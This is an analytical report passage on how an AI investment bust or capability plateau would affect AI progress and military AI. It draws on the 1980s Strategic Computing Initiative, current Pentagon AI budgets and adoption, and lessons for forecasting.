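The worked example freezes the training budget, but a fall in investment mainly reduces purchases of new equipment. The chips already in data centres would keep working. Epoch estimates that the computing power sold each quarter has been growing 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, about 60% of all AI compute ever sold is less than a year old. If spending on new chips froze and performance per dollar kept rising 1.49-fold a year, the total would still grow by almost 90% in the following year. If spending halved, the total would grow by about 45%.

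With more chips and less money to rent them, rental prices would fall, which would help any AI company that still had cash. Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?* suggests that survivors could buy compute for "cents on the dollar" and perhaps even speed up their research. After the dotcom crash, surviving companies could also hire skilled developers for less than during the boom. But if investors became unwilling to fund anyone, cheap chips would do little for progress at the frontier.

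AI equipment would not stay useful for as long as the railways or the ducts that telecom companies dug for their cables. Shane Greenstein of Harvard Business School told Transformer that AI data centres may have a working life of only three to five years and are poorly suited to other kinds of computing. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* (2025) warns that they could become stranded assets, losing most of their value long before their owners expected. Researchers could still use a data centre that had lost its owner money, as long as somebody paid for its electricity. But cheap five-year-old chips would be useful only briefly, so a bust lasting most of a decade would waste much of what the boom had built.

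Developers could also sustain training for a while by shifting compute from other work. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that training compute could keep growing fivefold a year for one or two years after growth in total compute slowed, if laboratories devoted a larger share to training. OpenAI used about half its compute in 2025 to serve customers. It could shift some of that to training, but it would lose revenue just when money was short. A fall in funding might therefore take a year or two to affect the abilities of new models.

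AI assistants could offset some of the slowdown, but they would run on the same scarce chips, and their ideas would still need testing.

A fall in funding would threaten the largest training runs most. Hobbs and colleagues point out that these runs depend on continued economic returns, and a company in trouble could easily postpone one huge run to keep its existing products going. Since some algorithms show their value only at large scale, cancelling the biggest runs could slow progress more than the amount saved would suggest. The smooth percentages in the table don't reflect this, because half the money for a training run may buy no useful model.

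Work on smaller models would slow less. Mertens and colleagues found that, among major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest score fell about 50-fold over the period they studied. Even if the best models barely improved, today's abilities could come to require much less compute to reproduce.

### Could governments or China fill the gap?

Replacing half of what the four largest US companies plan to spend in 2026 would cost about $365 billion a year, far more than any government spends on AI. Supplying one frontier laboratory with compute would cost much less. Anthropic's compute bill is close to $40 billion a year, and customers already cover much of it. A government that mainly wanted to stay at the frontier could therefore rescue a laboratory without rescuing the industry. Hobbs and colleagues think geopolitical division could prompt large national investments, but could also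 cut developers off from chips, data and skilled people.

China is the country most likely to keep investing through an American bust. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) argues that China's mix of state investment, subsidies and private capital gives its AI companies some protection, and that they could win customers abroad with cheap open models. The crash in Shanghai's technology shares showed that this protection is only partial.

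Chinese developers would be better at spreading existing abilities than at replacing American spending at the frontier. Some of their progress may come from distillation, in which a smaller model is trained on a stronger model's answers. Distillation becomes less useful if the stronger models stop improving. Chinese developers also need large numbers of advanced chips, which US export controls can restrict.

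### How quickly could progress resume?

Progress could be unusually fast after a slump. Leicht (2024) argues in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared* that computing keeps getting cheaper during a plateau, so developers can suddenly use much more of it when investment returns. If the amount of computing a dollar buys grew 1.4-fold a year, it would be 2.7 times as large after three years. If algorithms had also improved at half their former rate, the same budget would provide about 14 times as much effective compute as before the slump, roughly the increase that a single year of the boom used to bring.

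The rebound would be slower if chipmakers had stopped expanding. Epoch AI estimates that a new cutting-edge chip factory takes four to five years to plan and build, and a very large data centre takes one to three. If manufacturers cancelled factories in 2027, the resulting chip shortage might not appear until 2031 or 2032, when investors could already be eager to spend again.

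## How did military AI fare in the 1980s boom and bust?

When the last AI winter began, the Pentagon was partway through the Strategic Computing Initiative, a plan to build intelligent machines for the army, air force and navy. The programme ran from 1983 to 1993 and cost about $1 billion, on top of what DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, already spent on computing. It is the best historical case for seeing how a military AI forecast held up through a funding boom and bust, because DARPA wrote down in advance what the machines would do.

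The fullest account is Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002). DARPA commissioned the history, but it argued with the two historians over who would control the conclusions and withdrew its funding before they had finished. They therefore had little reason to flatter the agency, though they never got complete access to its records.

### Japan's challenge and DARPA's answer

In 1982 Japan's trade ministry started the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build computers that could reason from facts and rules. The machines would have many processors working in parallel on programs written in the logic language Prolog. American officials feared losing their lead in computing, on which their weapons increasingly depended. The Japanese project ended in the early 1990s with some working parallel computers but nothing like the intelligent machines its planners had hoped for. The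 threat that had helped win support for the American programme was therefore much weaker than it had looked.

Two DARPA officials disagreed about how to respond. Robert Kahn, who ran the computing office, wanted to fund better chips, parallel computers and AI software, and let the applications follow. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, thought Congress would fund only things it could picture. While Kahn was in hospital in September 1983, Cooper had a colleague, Lynn Conway, rewrite the plan around three military applications, one for each service.

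DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983) argues that demanding applications would "pull" the basic technology forward. DARPA wanted machines that could cope with surprises on the spot, and the paper gives the example of a radar that had failed in a recent war. Attacking aircraft came over the horizon in groups of four and then split up in four directions. The radar kept pointing at the middle of the group until it had lost all four, and programmers back home took several days to correct the software.

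The timelines for all three applications ran to 1993. At the start, the most powerful conventional computers could execute 30 to 40 million instructions a second.

| | What DARPA planned | Computing it expected to need |
|---|---|---|
| **Autonomous Land Vehicle (army)** | Drive up to 50 km across country at up to 60 km/h, find targets and report back | 10–100 billion instructions a second, in a box small enough to fit on board |
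| **Pilot's Associate (air force)** | Monitor the aircraft, replan missions, suggest tactics and understand spoken orders | Expert systems that could simulate 100 seconds of events in 20 |
| **Battle management (navy)** | Work out the enemy's likely intentions, simulate possible responses and turn the commander's choice into a plan | 20,000 rules, at 10 billion instructions a second |

DARPA expected to spend about $600 million in the first five years. The schedule was obviously weak because the applications started at the same time as the research they were supposed to use. Some of the researchers whose vision software was meant for the land vehicle did not have contracts until 1986, after the vehicle's first two public demonstrations.

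### The Autonomous Land Vehicle

The land vehicle was the most ambitious of the three. DARPA's Clint Kelly, who organised the applications, asked experienced vision researchers what they could achieve and by when. He thought their answers far too cautious and added about 20%. The researchers objected, and the two sides settled on targets that they still thought were too hard and Kelly thought were too easy.

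The aerospace company Martin Marietta won the main contract in August 1984 and built an eight-wheeled, box-shaped vehicle about three metres high. A video camera sent images to a computer, which looked for the edges of the road and calculated a line of points down the middle. A second program checked those points against earlier images and plotted a path, and a third steered. In May 1985 the vehicle covered 1,016 metres of paved road in 1,060 seconds, about 3.5 km/h. It steered by camera for 86% of the distance and by stored data for the rest.

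Progress after that looked good. In the summer of 1987 the vehicle crossed open country on a route its own software chose, avoiding gullies and bushes. That November it averaged 14 km/h on a road and steered around plastic dustbins at up to 8 km/h.

But the vision software worked only in narrow conditions. Dirt on the tarmac, patches from road repairs and low autumn sun could all cause errors, and Time magazine reported that the software mixed up shadows and logs. The engineers tried four road-following programs in turn. The first sometimes indicated that the road had folded back on itself, the second worked only on flat ground, the third failed on curves, and the fourth was too slow for the vehicle's computers. One contractor's obstacle-avoidance software worked on roads but not in a car park.

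The demonstrations made this harder to fix, because Martin Marietta had to show something new every few months. It therefore chose reliable parts and software written for the next test, and had little time to try the researchers' riskier ideas. In early November 1987 a review panel criticised the project for being driven by its demonstrations, and DARPA dropped the remaining milestones. The army had no requirement for a robot vehicle, and one officer complained that this one was huge, slow and painted white. DARPA cancelled the project in April 1988, after spending more than $13 million on the first phase.

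Faster computers alone would not have saved it. Roland and Shiman conclude that of all the programme's AI research, vision gained least from extra computing power. The machines could process images quickly, but nobody knew how to write software that interpreted them as well as a person does. By 1987 DARPA had already abandoned its goal of achieving battlefield reconnaissance by 1993.

### The Pilot's Associate

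The air force did want its application, the Pilot's Associate, and its own laboratory in Ohio did most of the planning. The design combined five expert systems, which covered mission planning, the state of the aircraft, the situation around it, tactics and communication with the pilot. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* describes a version that Lockheed demonstrated in March 1988. It dealt with a stuck fuel valve, replanned a mission and advised the pilot on evasive action.

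It also took three hours to process 30 minutes of simulated flight, so it was six times too slow. Nobody considered this a failure, because the planners had counted on having parallel computers around 1990, and computers did improve about as quickly as they had hoped. The air force was pleased enough to hope for a system in aircraft within three years. After another successful demonstration in November 1989, the air force began preparing the system for combat conditions.

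The project ended around 1991 without reaching its goal. The five expert systems sometimes gave the pilot conflicting advice, which Lockheed reduced by adding a model of what the pilot was trying to do. The software also could not reliably recognise certain manoeuvres or predict the positions they would lead to, and this was harder to fix. The air force officers in charge wrote in 1991 that the design had often needed "nonexistent technology". As with the land vehicle, DARPA had forecast the hardware quite well but badly misjudged what the software would be able to do.

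### Battle management for the navy

The navy's application succeeded, at least in part. Its developers set up computers near the Pacific Fleet's headquarters at Pearl Harbor that received the same data as the headquarters but could not affect real operations. Experienced officers tried each version and told the developers what to change. The first of five planned expert systems, which tracked the readiness of ships and helped assign them, arrived in June 1986. By 1987, some planning tasks that had taken staff 15 hours took 90 minutes.

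A related system went to sea for testing in 1986, although it could not yet keep up with events. Many of its developers at Carnegie Mellon University had no security clearance, so they had to work with invented data and hand over a new version twice a year to find out how it performed on real data.

By 1987 the navy was using a much narrower system than the adviser DARPA had described. It helped officers keep track of their own ships, which is far easier than working out what an enemy intends. The other four expert systems at Pearl Harbor were further behind. Roland and Shiman still judge the navy project the most successful of the original applications, and they credit the navy's close involvement. The choice of task probably mattered as much, because the navy already had the data in usable form and an officer could check the answer before anyone acted on it.

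### New leaders and the cuts

By the end of 1985, DARPA had spent more than $100 million on 92 projects, but only a handful of the original planners who had made the promises were still there. Cooper had left in July and Robert Kahn in September. A budget squeeze in 1986 reduced Carnegie Mellon's proposed fleet of up to five research vehicles to one.

Jack Schwartz took over DARPA's computing office in November 1987. He thought DARPA should "surf" rather than "dog paddle", meaning that it should back technologies that were about to take off, and he did not believe AI was one of them. According to the writer Pamela McCorduck, he cut AI research "deeply and brutally". The computing programme survived this AI winter and continued until 1993, but its leaders replaced the goal of machine intelligence with high-performance computing.

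Schwartz was not solely to blame for what happened to the applications. The panel that criticised the land vehicle met in the month he arrived and included researchers as well as officials. The Pilot's Associate continued after he left the job in September 1989.

### What outlived the programme

The most famous survivor is the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART), which planned the movement of troops and supplies. The US military introduced it in 1991 and used it in the Gulf War. Its admirers claim that by 1995 it had saved as much money as DARPA had spent on AI research in the previous thirty years.

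That claim needs some caution because the saving depends on a guess about what transport would have cost with other planning tools, and anyone defending DARPA's budget had a reason to guess high. It also attributes the whole saving to DART, although the armed forces might soon have bought or written something similar. But even a tenth of the claimed amount would have been an excellent return on one piece of software.

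Speech recognition did well too. By 1987 a Carnegie Mellon system could recognise 1,000 words in real time with more than 90% accuracy. In parallel computing, the programme supported the university's Warp machine, and Intel helped to make a smaller version around 1990. Warp was a systolic array, a grid or line of processors that pass data from one to the next in a steady rhythm. Systolic arrays predate the programme, and Google's TPU chips use them today.

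DARPA had also paid Carnegie Mellon to build a self-driving van, Navlab, that could drive very slowly while researchers on board fixed its software. In 1988 Dean Pomerleau, a student there, published ALVINN, a neural network that learned to steer from about 1,200 simulated images of roads. Roland and Shiman note that the Strategic Computing Initiative had discounted neural networks. In 1995 a later Navlab drove itself for 98% of a journey from Washington, DC, to San Diego, using a vision system that combined a neural network with other methods.

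The cancelled army vehicle also contributed, mainly by exposing the weaknesses of vision software outside the laboratory. *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (National Academies, 2002) calls the vehicle "the next major advance in outdoor autonomous mobility".

### Did overpromising lead the military to abandon useful work?

Ciocca, Horowitz and Kahn (2021) argue in *The Perils of Overhyping Artificial Intelligence* that the programme promised too much, that the Pentagon judged it a failure, and that it led to a long AI winter in which funders, including the armed forces, abandoned promising research. They fear that inflated expectations and impatience with setbacks could lead the United States to repeat the mistake.

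The evidence supports the first part of this account well. The land vehicle needed at least 250 times the computing power of the best conventional machines of 1983, and software that nobody knew how to write. Kelly raised the researchers' own estimates. The computing press called the plan "remarkably ambitious", but few commentators seem to have worried that a failure would damage the whole field. Researchers mostly welcomed the money and considered the claims DARPA's responsibility.

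It is much less clear that the programme's failure brought on the winter. Attendance at AI conferences was already falling and the market for Lisp machines had collapsed before DARPA cancelled any of the three applications. Companies were giving up on expert systems for their own reasons. DARPA's cuts probably made the winter harsher for researchers, but customers would have been disappointed anyway.

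The evidence that the military abandoned AI is mixed. Schwartz's cuts are the best evidence that it did, since they fell on AI research in general and not only on failed projects. But the navy kept its system, the military used DART in war, and Carnegie Mellon continued to work on driving. In the early 1990s DARPA started new projects on unmanned ground vehicles, this time with the army's support and some of its money. The air force dropped the Pilot's Associate after five years of development, but the project had run into problems that nobody could solve, so this looks more like a reasonable decision than a panic.

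*ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, offers a rival explanation for the disappointments. It suggests that many of the goals were premature, perhaps because of bottlenecks that better management could not have removed. If so, modest promises would not have produced a working robot scout by 1993, but they might have protected the research budget afterwards, because officials would have been less disappointed.

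But modest promises might also have meant a smaller budget from the start. Cooper put the applications at the centre of the plan because he doubted that Congress would pay for better computers in general. If he was right, the exaggeration that Ciocca and colleagues criticise also secured the money for speech recognition, Warp and Navlab. Their argument would be stronger if they could show that a more honest plan would have raised as much money.

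Missed goals don't always make the Pentagon impatient, either. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024) examined its calls for research proposals from 2007 to 2023 and found a recurring pattern in which officials praised recent progress, admitted that a problem remained and used the problem to justify more funding. Enthusiasm for AI was growing in most of those years, so the pattern can't show how officials would behave in a bust. But it suggests that the mood around AI matters more than whether a particular project has met its targets.

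### How long the bust took to reach the armed forces

The cuts of 1987 and 1988 did not immediately affect what the armed forces could use. The navy's first system was already working when the cuts began, and DART arrived about three years later, while the civilian AI industry was in deep trouble. Judged by the systems in service, military AI kept improving well into the AI winter. Both systems applied existing techniques to planning and record-keeping, so they needed engineers and willing customers more than new discoveries.

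A bust in research should do most of its damage later, to systems that still depend on discoveries. This damage is harder to measure, because nobody can list the equipment that would have existed by 2000 without the bust. The land vehicle gives a rough idea of the timescale. DARPA had planned for it to drive 50 km across country by 1993. In 2005 five driverless vehicles finished a desert race of about 212 km organised by DARPA, although they followed a route supplied as satellite coordinates and did no scouting. Development therefore took at least 22 years, rather than the ten DARPA had forecast.

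The funding cuts can explain only a small part of that delay. DARPA started its next programme for autonomous vehicles about four years after it cancelled the land vehicle, and research continued throughout. Carnegie Mellon then fitted its software to an army truck, which reached 62 miles an hour on the highway. The army could restart quickly because an experienced team had stayed together through the winter, and keeping it going had been cheap. The university had originally offered to build two Navlabs for less than $1.2 million, under a tenth of what DARPA spent on the first phase of the vehicle it cancelled.

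## What would a plateau or a collapse do to military AI now?

In the 1980s the Pentagon paid for much of the AI research it hoped to use. It now buys AI that companies developed mainly for civilian customers, so trouble in the civilian industry could affect it more directly. Military systems that use frontier models are much more exposed than those that don't.

### Which systems use commercial frontier models?

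The US military uses frontier models mostly for office work, intelligence and planning. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that in August, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for unclassified work. Classified systems use such models too. The best known is Palantir's Maven, which combines intelligence from many sources and helps officers find and choose targets.

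Until 2026 the Pentagon relied on a single developer, Anthropic, for its classified AI work. Anthropic insisted on contract terms restricting the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon rejected those terms and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a decision Anthropic is fighting in court. By September about 90% of the classified work had moved to other developers' models, according to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael said that depending on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because its developer might have fallen behind.

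A drone that attacks vehicles needs much simpler software. It has to recognise a target in a camera image and steer towards it, perhaps after jamming has cut its radio link, so the software must run on a small onboard computer. Frontier models are far too large for that, so developers train small image-recognition networks instead. They could keep improving these networks even if every chatbot company failed.

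However, drones can depend on the AI boom in less obvious ways. The satellite internet service Starlink has supported Ukraine's use of cheap drones, according to Bego (2026) in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, a paper for the think tank Chatham House. Starlink belongs to SpaceX, which has borrowed heavily during the boom.

### What the Pentagon spends

The Pentagon requested $58.5 billion for AI in fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. Washington Technology's *A $1.5 trillion defense budget* (2026) breaks down most of it: $46 billion for computing infrastructure, $6.8 billion to integrate commercial and in-house AI, and $2.2 billion for research and development. The Pentagon also requested $54.6 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops and buys drones. The group had $225.9 million in fiscal 2026, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon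 officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026).

The table converts these sums into days of capital expenditure by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, which together spent about $2.3 billion a day between July and September. The last row comes from *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026), which counts federal contracts that mention AI in their descriptions.

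| | Amount | Days of spending by the four companies |
|---|---|---|
| **AI request for fiscal 2027** | $58.5 billion | 26 |
| **The same request without the $46 billion for computing** | $12.5 billion | 5 |
| **Request for the autonomous warfare group** | $54.6 billion | 24 |
| **Money committed to federal AI contracts, September 2023 to March 2026** | $7.2 billion | 3 |

The contracts in the last row could eventually be worth $91.8 billion, nearly all of it for defence, but the government has committed only 8% of that. The count misses contracts that include AI but don't use the term, so the true total is higher. Even so, the Pentagon is a small customer by the industry's standards.

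Congress may never approve much of the requested money. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) puts the $46 billion for computing and $53.6 billion for drones in a separate $350 billion package. The package depends on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures with a simple majority. Two senior Republican senators indicated in June that such a bill was unlikely to pass (Freedberg, 2026, *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was still asking for $50 billion of that money in October (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*). Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, so Republicans have weeks left to pass the package on their own.

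The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* offers much less. Its bill provides $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, including an extra $3 billion for the autonomous warfare group. That $3 billion would still be 13 times the group's entire fiscal 2026 budget. Michael said in June that without the full package the Pentagon would buy less and move more slowly, and might give up some expensive traditional weapons to protect its drone programme.

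The war with Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, has also squeezed AI budgets. Lackey (2026) explains in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* that military commands buy most of their AI software from the same accounts that pay for training and maintenance. The war cost an estimated $34 billion to $42 billion and drained those accounts. Lackey works for Onebrief, which sells planning software to the military, so he has an interest in the argument. But the navy's top officer confirmed that his service was already cutting training exercises and flying hours. Military AI can evidently run short of money during a civilian boom, because its budget depends on Congress and the demands of war.

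### Forces have yet to absorb what exists

Maven began in 2017 as a project to recognise objects in drone video. Nine years later, in the war with Iran, it helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. If the press reports are right, the armed forces were using Maven to strike targets quickly before they had learned to use it safely.

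The war in Ukraine has shown since 2022 how much an army can do with cheap, disposable drones and commercial technology. The Pentagon's first large attempt to follow, Replicator, aimed to buy thousands of low-cost drones. The Pentagon's much bigger drone plan dates from April 2026, more than four years after Russia's full-scale invasion. Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command only in October, and officials were still setting deadlines for organising it two months later, as Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticises the armed forces for being slow to buy new technology and for applying the lessons of recent wars slowly and incompletely.

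Office software lags as well. One US official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude at home. GenAI.mil didn't let the official build agents, connect other software to the models or use them inside an email inbox. This is one person's estimate, but the models are similar, so most of the twelvefold difference must come from how the Pentagon lets people use them.

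### If capabilities plateau

A plateau would leave armed forces with years of useful work to do. They could give staff the tools that civilians already have, connect models to more of their data, and train officers to notice when a system is wrong. The navy's planning software kept improving during the last AI winter through better use of existing techniques.

Drone guidance might not be affected if only language models stopped improving. If the stall were limited to vision and robotics, headquarters software would keep getting better while drones and ground robots stayed as they were.

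In a plateau, rivals would catch up quickly. The length of the tasks that leading models can complete has recently doubled every 3.6 months. If a rival's models are nine months behind and improving at the same pace, the leader's models can complete tasks almost six times as long. If the leader then stops improving and the rival doesn't, the rival catches up in nine months. After that, the advantage would go to whichever side made better use of equally capable models. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a paper for the research organisation RAND, treats military adoption as a separate race from building the best model. The United States leads in building frontier models, but its own senators say it adopts new technology slowly, so a plateau would remove its main advantage and expose a weakness.

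Today's limits on reliability would also persist. A target-recognition system that was right 97% of the time, like the best models on Google's exam of easy questions, would misidentify 30 objects in every 1,000. If its mistakes clustered on particular kinds of image, an enemy could find and exploit those weaknesses, for example with decoys. Armed forces would need people to check the results, but at one target every 86 seconds, they would have little time to do so unless many people shared the work.

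### Do institutions matter more than algorithms?

Jon Lindsay, a scholar of military technology, argues that better algorithms were never going to transform war on their own. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, which he wrote when ChatGPT was still new, divides a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. AI automates prediction, in the broad sense of filling in missing information. A weather model can predict rain, but deciding whether to carry an umbrella also takes judgement about how much you mind getting wet. As prediction becomes easier, good data and good judgement become more valuable because organisations still lack them.

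Businesses can supply both because they work within stable institutions. They share technical standards, keep to contracts, collect millions of similar cases and usually agree on what they want. In war the enemy hides and lies, each campaign is different, and allies and politicians argue about the goal. Lindsay examines eight conditions that favour machine learning, including plentiful examples, clear feedback and a task that doesn't change quickly, and finds that war makes all of them hard to meet except perhaps a tolerance for error. In his view, military AI works best on well-defined, stable problems such as logistics, administration and some intelligence work.

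He draws on the computer scientist David Parnas, who resigned in the 1980s from a panel advising on President Reagan's planned missile shield. Parnas said nobody could test the shield's software realistically before the war it was meant for, and that its designers would have to guess what enemy missiles and decoys would look like. Other military software became reliable because programmers repaired it in the field, but a nuclear attack lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for repairs.

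More general models weaken several of these points. Lindsay describes all the AI of his day as narrow, and one of his eight conditions is that a task should not need long reasoning or common sense. The best models can now finish some tasks that take a person a week, and they can read disorganised reports without needing thousands of examples of each kind. They can also rewrite software much faster than the programmers Parnas wrote about, which would help an army respond when an enemy changes its equipment.

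Models can't supply information that nobody collected, or settle what a government is trying to achieve. If outdated intelligence caused the strike on the school in Minab, a more capable model working from the same records might have made the same mistake. Tests by METR and Epoch AI this year also found that models are still weak at judgement and at learning from experience. General models have probably eased Lindsay's limits a great deal in headquarters, where documents are plentiful and there is time to check, but much less in combat. If Lindsay is right that institutions are the main obstacle, a plateau would harm armed forces less than it would harm AI companies, because armed forces can improve their data, training and procedures without better models.

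### If funding collapses

A funding collapse would threaten the supply of AI that armed forces already use. Joshua Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Breaking Defense that damage to the leading developers would spread to other AI companies, because most can't afford to train their own large models. The military buys from many such companies. A planning tool could stop working properly if the developer of its underlying model went bankrupt, even if the Pentagon had never dealt with that developer.

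The move away from Anthropic gives some idea of how long it takes to replace a supplier. The dispute came to a head in late February, and Michael expected to finish the move by the end of September, about seven months later. He said Maven's users preferred the newer ChatGPT models and found Grok faster, though he had reason to describe the switch favorably. It was also an easy test because several healthy competitors wanted the work, whereas in a collapse they might be in trouble too.

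AI companies that survived a crash would probably charge more. Chatham House expects American ones to shrink and raise their prices. OpenAI's losses are larger than its revenue, so it would have to more than double its prices and keep all its customers to break even through price increases alone. The Pentagon could afford that. Federal AI contracts have cost roughly $2.8 billion a year, and doubling that would add about 0.25% to a defence budget of $1.1 trillion. The difficulty would be finding the money in the right account, as Lackey's complaint shows. Smaller armed forces would find higher prices much harder to afford.

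### Bargains and their limits

A crash could also help the Pentagon. Breaking Defense's *For defense AI, bubble, bubble, toil and … bargains?*, a preview of 2026, interviewed Wallin and two retired generals who had led the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. They disagreed about how likely a serious crash was:

- **Jack Shanahan**, who founded the centre, said "the bubble is real" and worried about circular financing.
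- **Michael Groen**, his successor, didn't think "bubble" was a fair word yet. He expected some companies to fail while the industry went on growing, as happened with the internet.
- **Wallin** expected a thinning-out among companies that sell similar office tools, with real danger only if a leading developer failed.

Events in 2026 have not settled the argument. AI shares fell sharply, as Shanahan might have expected, but Anthropic's record share offering fits Groen's view better.

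Shanahan thought that companies losing civilian customers might turn to the government as a reliable source of money. The Anthropic dispute suggests that this could give the government much more bargaining power. Anthropic was able to refuse the Pentagon's terms in 2026 because it had plenty of other customers and investors. A company close to bankruptcy would find it much harder to refuse a large contract that allowed "all lawful purposes".

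Defence work could rescue a small company but not a leading laboratory. All the money federal agencies committed to AI contracts in two and a half years would cover about two months of OpenAI's adjusted operating losses at the third-quarter rate. Newer defence technology companies get less than 1% of Pentagon contract spending, Lackey writes, and many depend on private investors until larger contracts arrive. Bego puts private investment in defence at more than $48 billion in 2025, much of it in large deals for AI and drone companies. If those investors cut their funding, drone makers could fail even though their guidance software relies little on frontier models.

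Wallin doubted that the Pentagon would find much cheap technology worth having, because AI hardware and software go out of date quickly without upgrades. He thought it would gain most from hiring skilled people. He is probably too pessimistic about hardware. An army that wants to run existing models on its own secure servers doesn't need the newest chips, and a 30% fall in chip prices would let it buy 43% more chips for the same money. Hiring would be harder than he implies, since good engineers find new jobs quickly and security clearances take time. A lack of clearances slowed the navy's AI project in the 1980s.

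### Carchidi's three effects

In *The AI bubble in Defense* (Nextgov, November 2025), the defence analyst Carchidi expected contractors to go back to selling AI under other names, such as "data analytics", if the bubble burst. With less money for research, they would also have to concentrate on specific weaknesses of existing models. Governments might take over basic research that companies had abandoned.

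The change of names is plausible, since researchers and companies also renamed their work in the last AI winter. It would also make a military downturn hard to measure. Denford and colleagues search contract descriptions for "AI" or "artificial intelligence", so their count would fall if contractors changed the label, even if the work continued. Washington Technology reports that the fiscal 2027 budget request already refers to AI directly less often than earlier requests, although it asks for far more money.

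Carchidi has a good precedent for government research in Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron, an early neural network machine that came out of work US defence agencies funded because they wanted to recognise targets automatically. But he doubts that Washington would do as much today, because its support for basic science has been weakening and it might follow the companies' favourite methods instead of backing neglected ones. China, India or the Gulf states could step in first. The Pentagon's request gives his doubts some support, with 21 times as much for computing infrastructure as for AI research and development. Still, $46 billion is more than Anthropic's present annual compute bill, so the Pentagon could keep some large-scale training going if it received the money and chose to.

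He advises contractors to find problems that current models solve 90% of the way and work on the remaining 10%. He cites RTX BBN Technologies, which is building a system for DARPA that combines a language model with formal logic to interpret regulations more accurately. This strategy would make sense in a plateau as well as a crash. But if models keep improving quickly, the next general model may solve the last 10% and make the contractor's work unnecessary.

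### Would China gain?

Chatham House expects cheap Chinese models to spread furthest if American companies retreat to wealthy customers and government contracts. Countries that built those models into power grids, telephone networks and government offices would find switching later expensive, and would risk espionage, hidden backdoors and remote shutdown.

The claim that state money protects Chinese AI companies looks weaker since this year's crash in Shanghai, which came while American shares were still close to their record. But the crash was not a funding collapse, and it did not make Chinese models less attractive to customers who want something cheap. Beijing could also keep paying for AI it considers strategic.

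Bego thinks a crash could shift attention from building the most advanced models to spreading and applying cheaper ones, and that China and smaller countries would be better placed in that competition. She also thinks the boom could continue, because governments that regard AI as vital to security may come under pressure to support the companies that build it.

Getting more advanced chips would directly strengthen China's armed forces, unlike selling chatbots to developing countries. Joseph Webster of the Atlantic Council think tank warns in *Thinking the Thinkable on an AI Market Correction* (War on the Rocks, 2025) that a crash could leave American chipmakers with unsold stock and a strong reason to demand looser export controls. China could use the chips to train better models and improve its robots and unmanned vehicles. Webster also fears that Washington might offer concessions over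 Taiwan in return for economic help.

The US loosened its controls on chip exports while the AI boom was still at full strength. In December 2025, President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China. According to an expert Webster quotes, the H200 has more than nine times the performance that export rules then allowed. A bust would add to the existing pressure to loosen controls, and of the ways China might gain from one, extra chips would probably help its military most. Its commanders would still face the problems Lindsay describes, including poor data, deceptive enemies and the difficulty of testing software before a war.

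## How should forecasts of military AI allow for a plateau or a collapse?

Forecasters of military AI can easily assume, without saying so, that civilian AI will keep improving and that someone will keep funding it. Past forecasts give some idea of how far to trust both that assumption and the people who reject it.

In *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020* (2018), the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon graded forecasts he had published in 2000. At the time of those forecasts, many American strategists expected a military revolution on the scale of the one in the 1930s and 1940s, which brought blitzkrieg, carrier warfare and nuclear weapons. They thought vehicles, rockets and other equipment were starting to improve about as fast as computer chips, which were improving exponentially. O'Hanlon doubted this. He divided military technology into 29 kinds and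 judged each one separately, starting with the limits set by physics. He then read the research literature to see what laboratories were working on, and asked experts to criticise his estimates.

He gave each technology one of three ratings for its likely progress over 20 years:

- **Moderate:** performance improves by a few per cent, or by 20% or so at most.
- **High:** forces can do existing tasks far better, perhaps by 50% to 100%.
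- **Revolutionary:** forces can do important things that they could not even attempt before.

He chose 20 years because many weapons take about that long to develop, so current research gives a fair idea of what forces will be using at the end of the period.

### How O'Hanlon's forecasts turned out

| Rating in 2000 | Number of technologies | Same rating in 2018 | New rating in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
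| **Revolutionary** | 2 | 2 | None |
| **High** | 8 | 0 | 7 moderate, 1 revolutionary |
| **Moderate** | 19 | 17 | 2 high |

By his own grading, O'Hanlon got 19 of the 29 right. Someone who had rated everything "moderate" would have got 24 right but missed all three revolutionary changes, in computer hardware, computer software and robotics. O'Hanlon correctly predicted the first two. A simple count of correct answers is therefore a poor way to judge forecasts of rare, important events. It would also give a high score to anyone who predicts every year that no AI winter will come.

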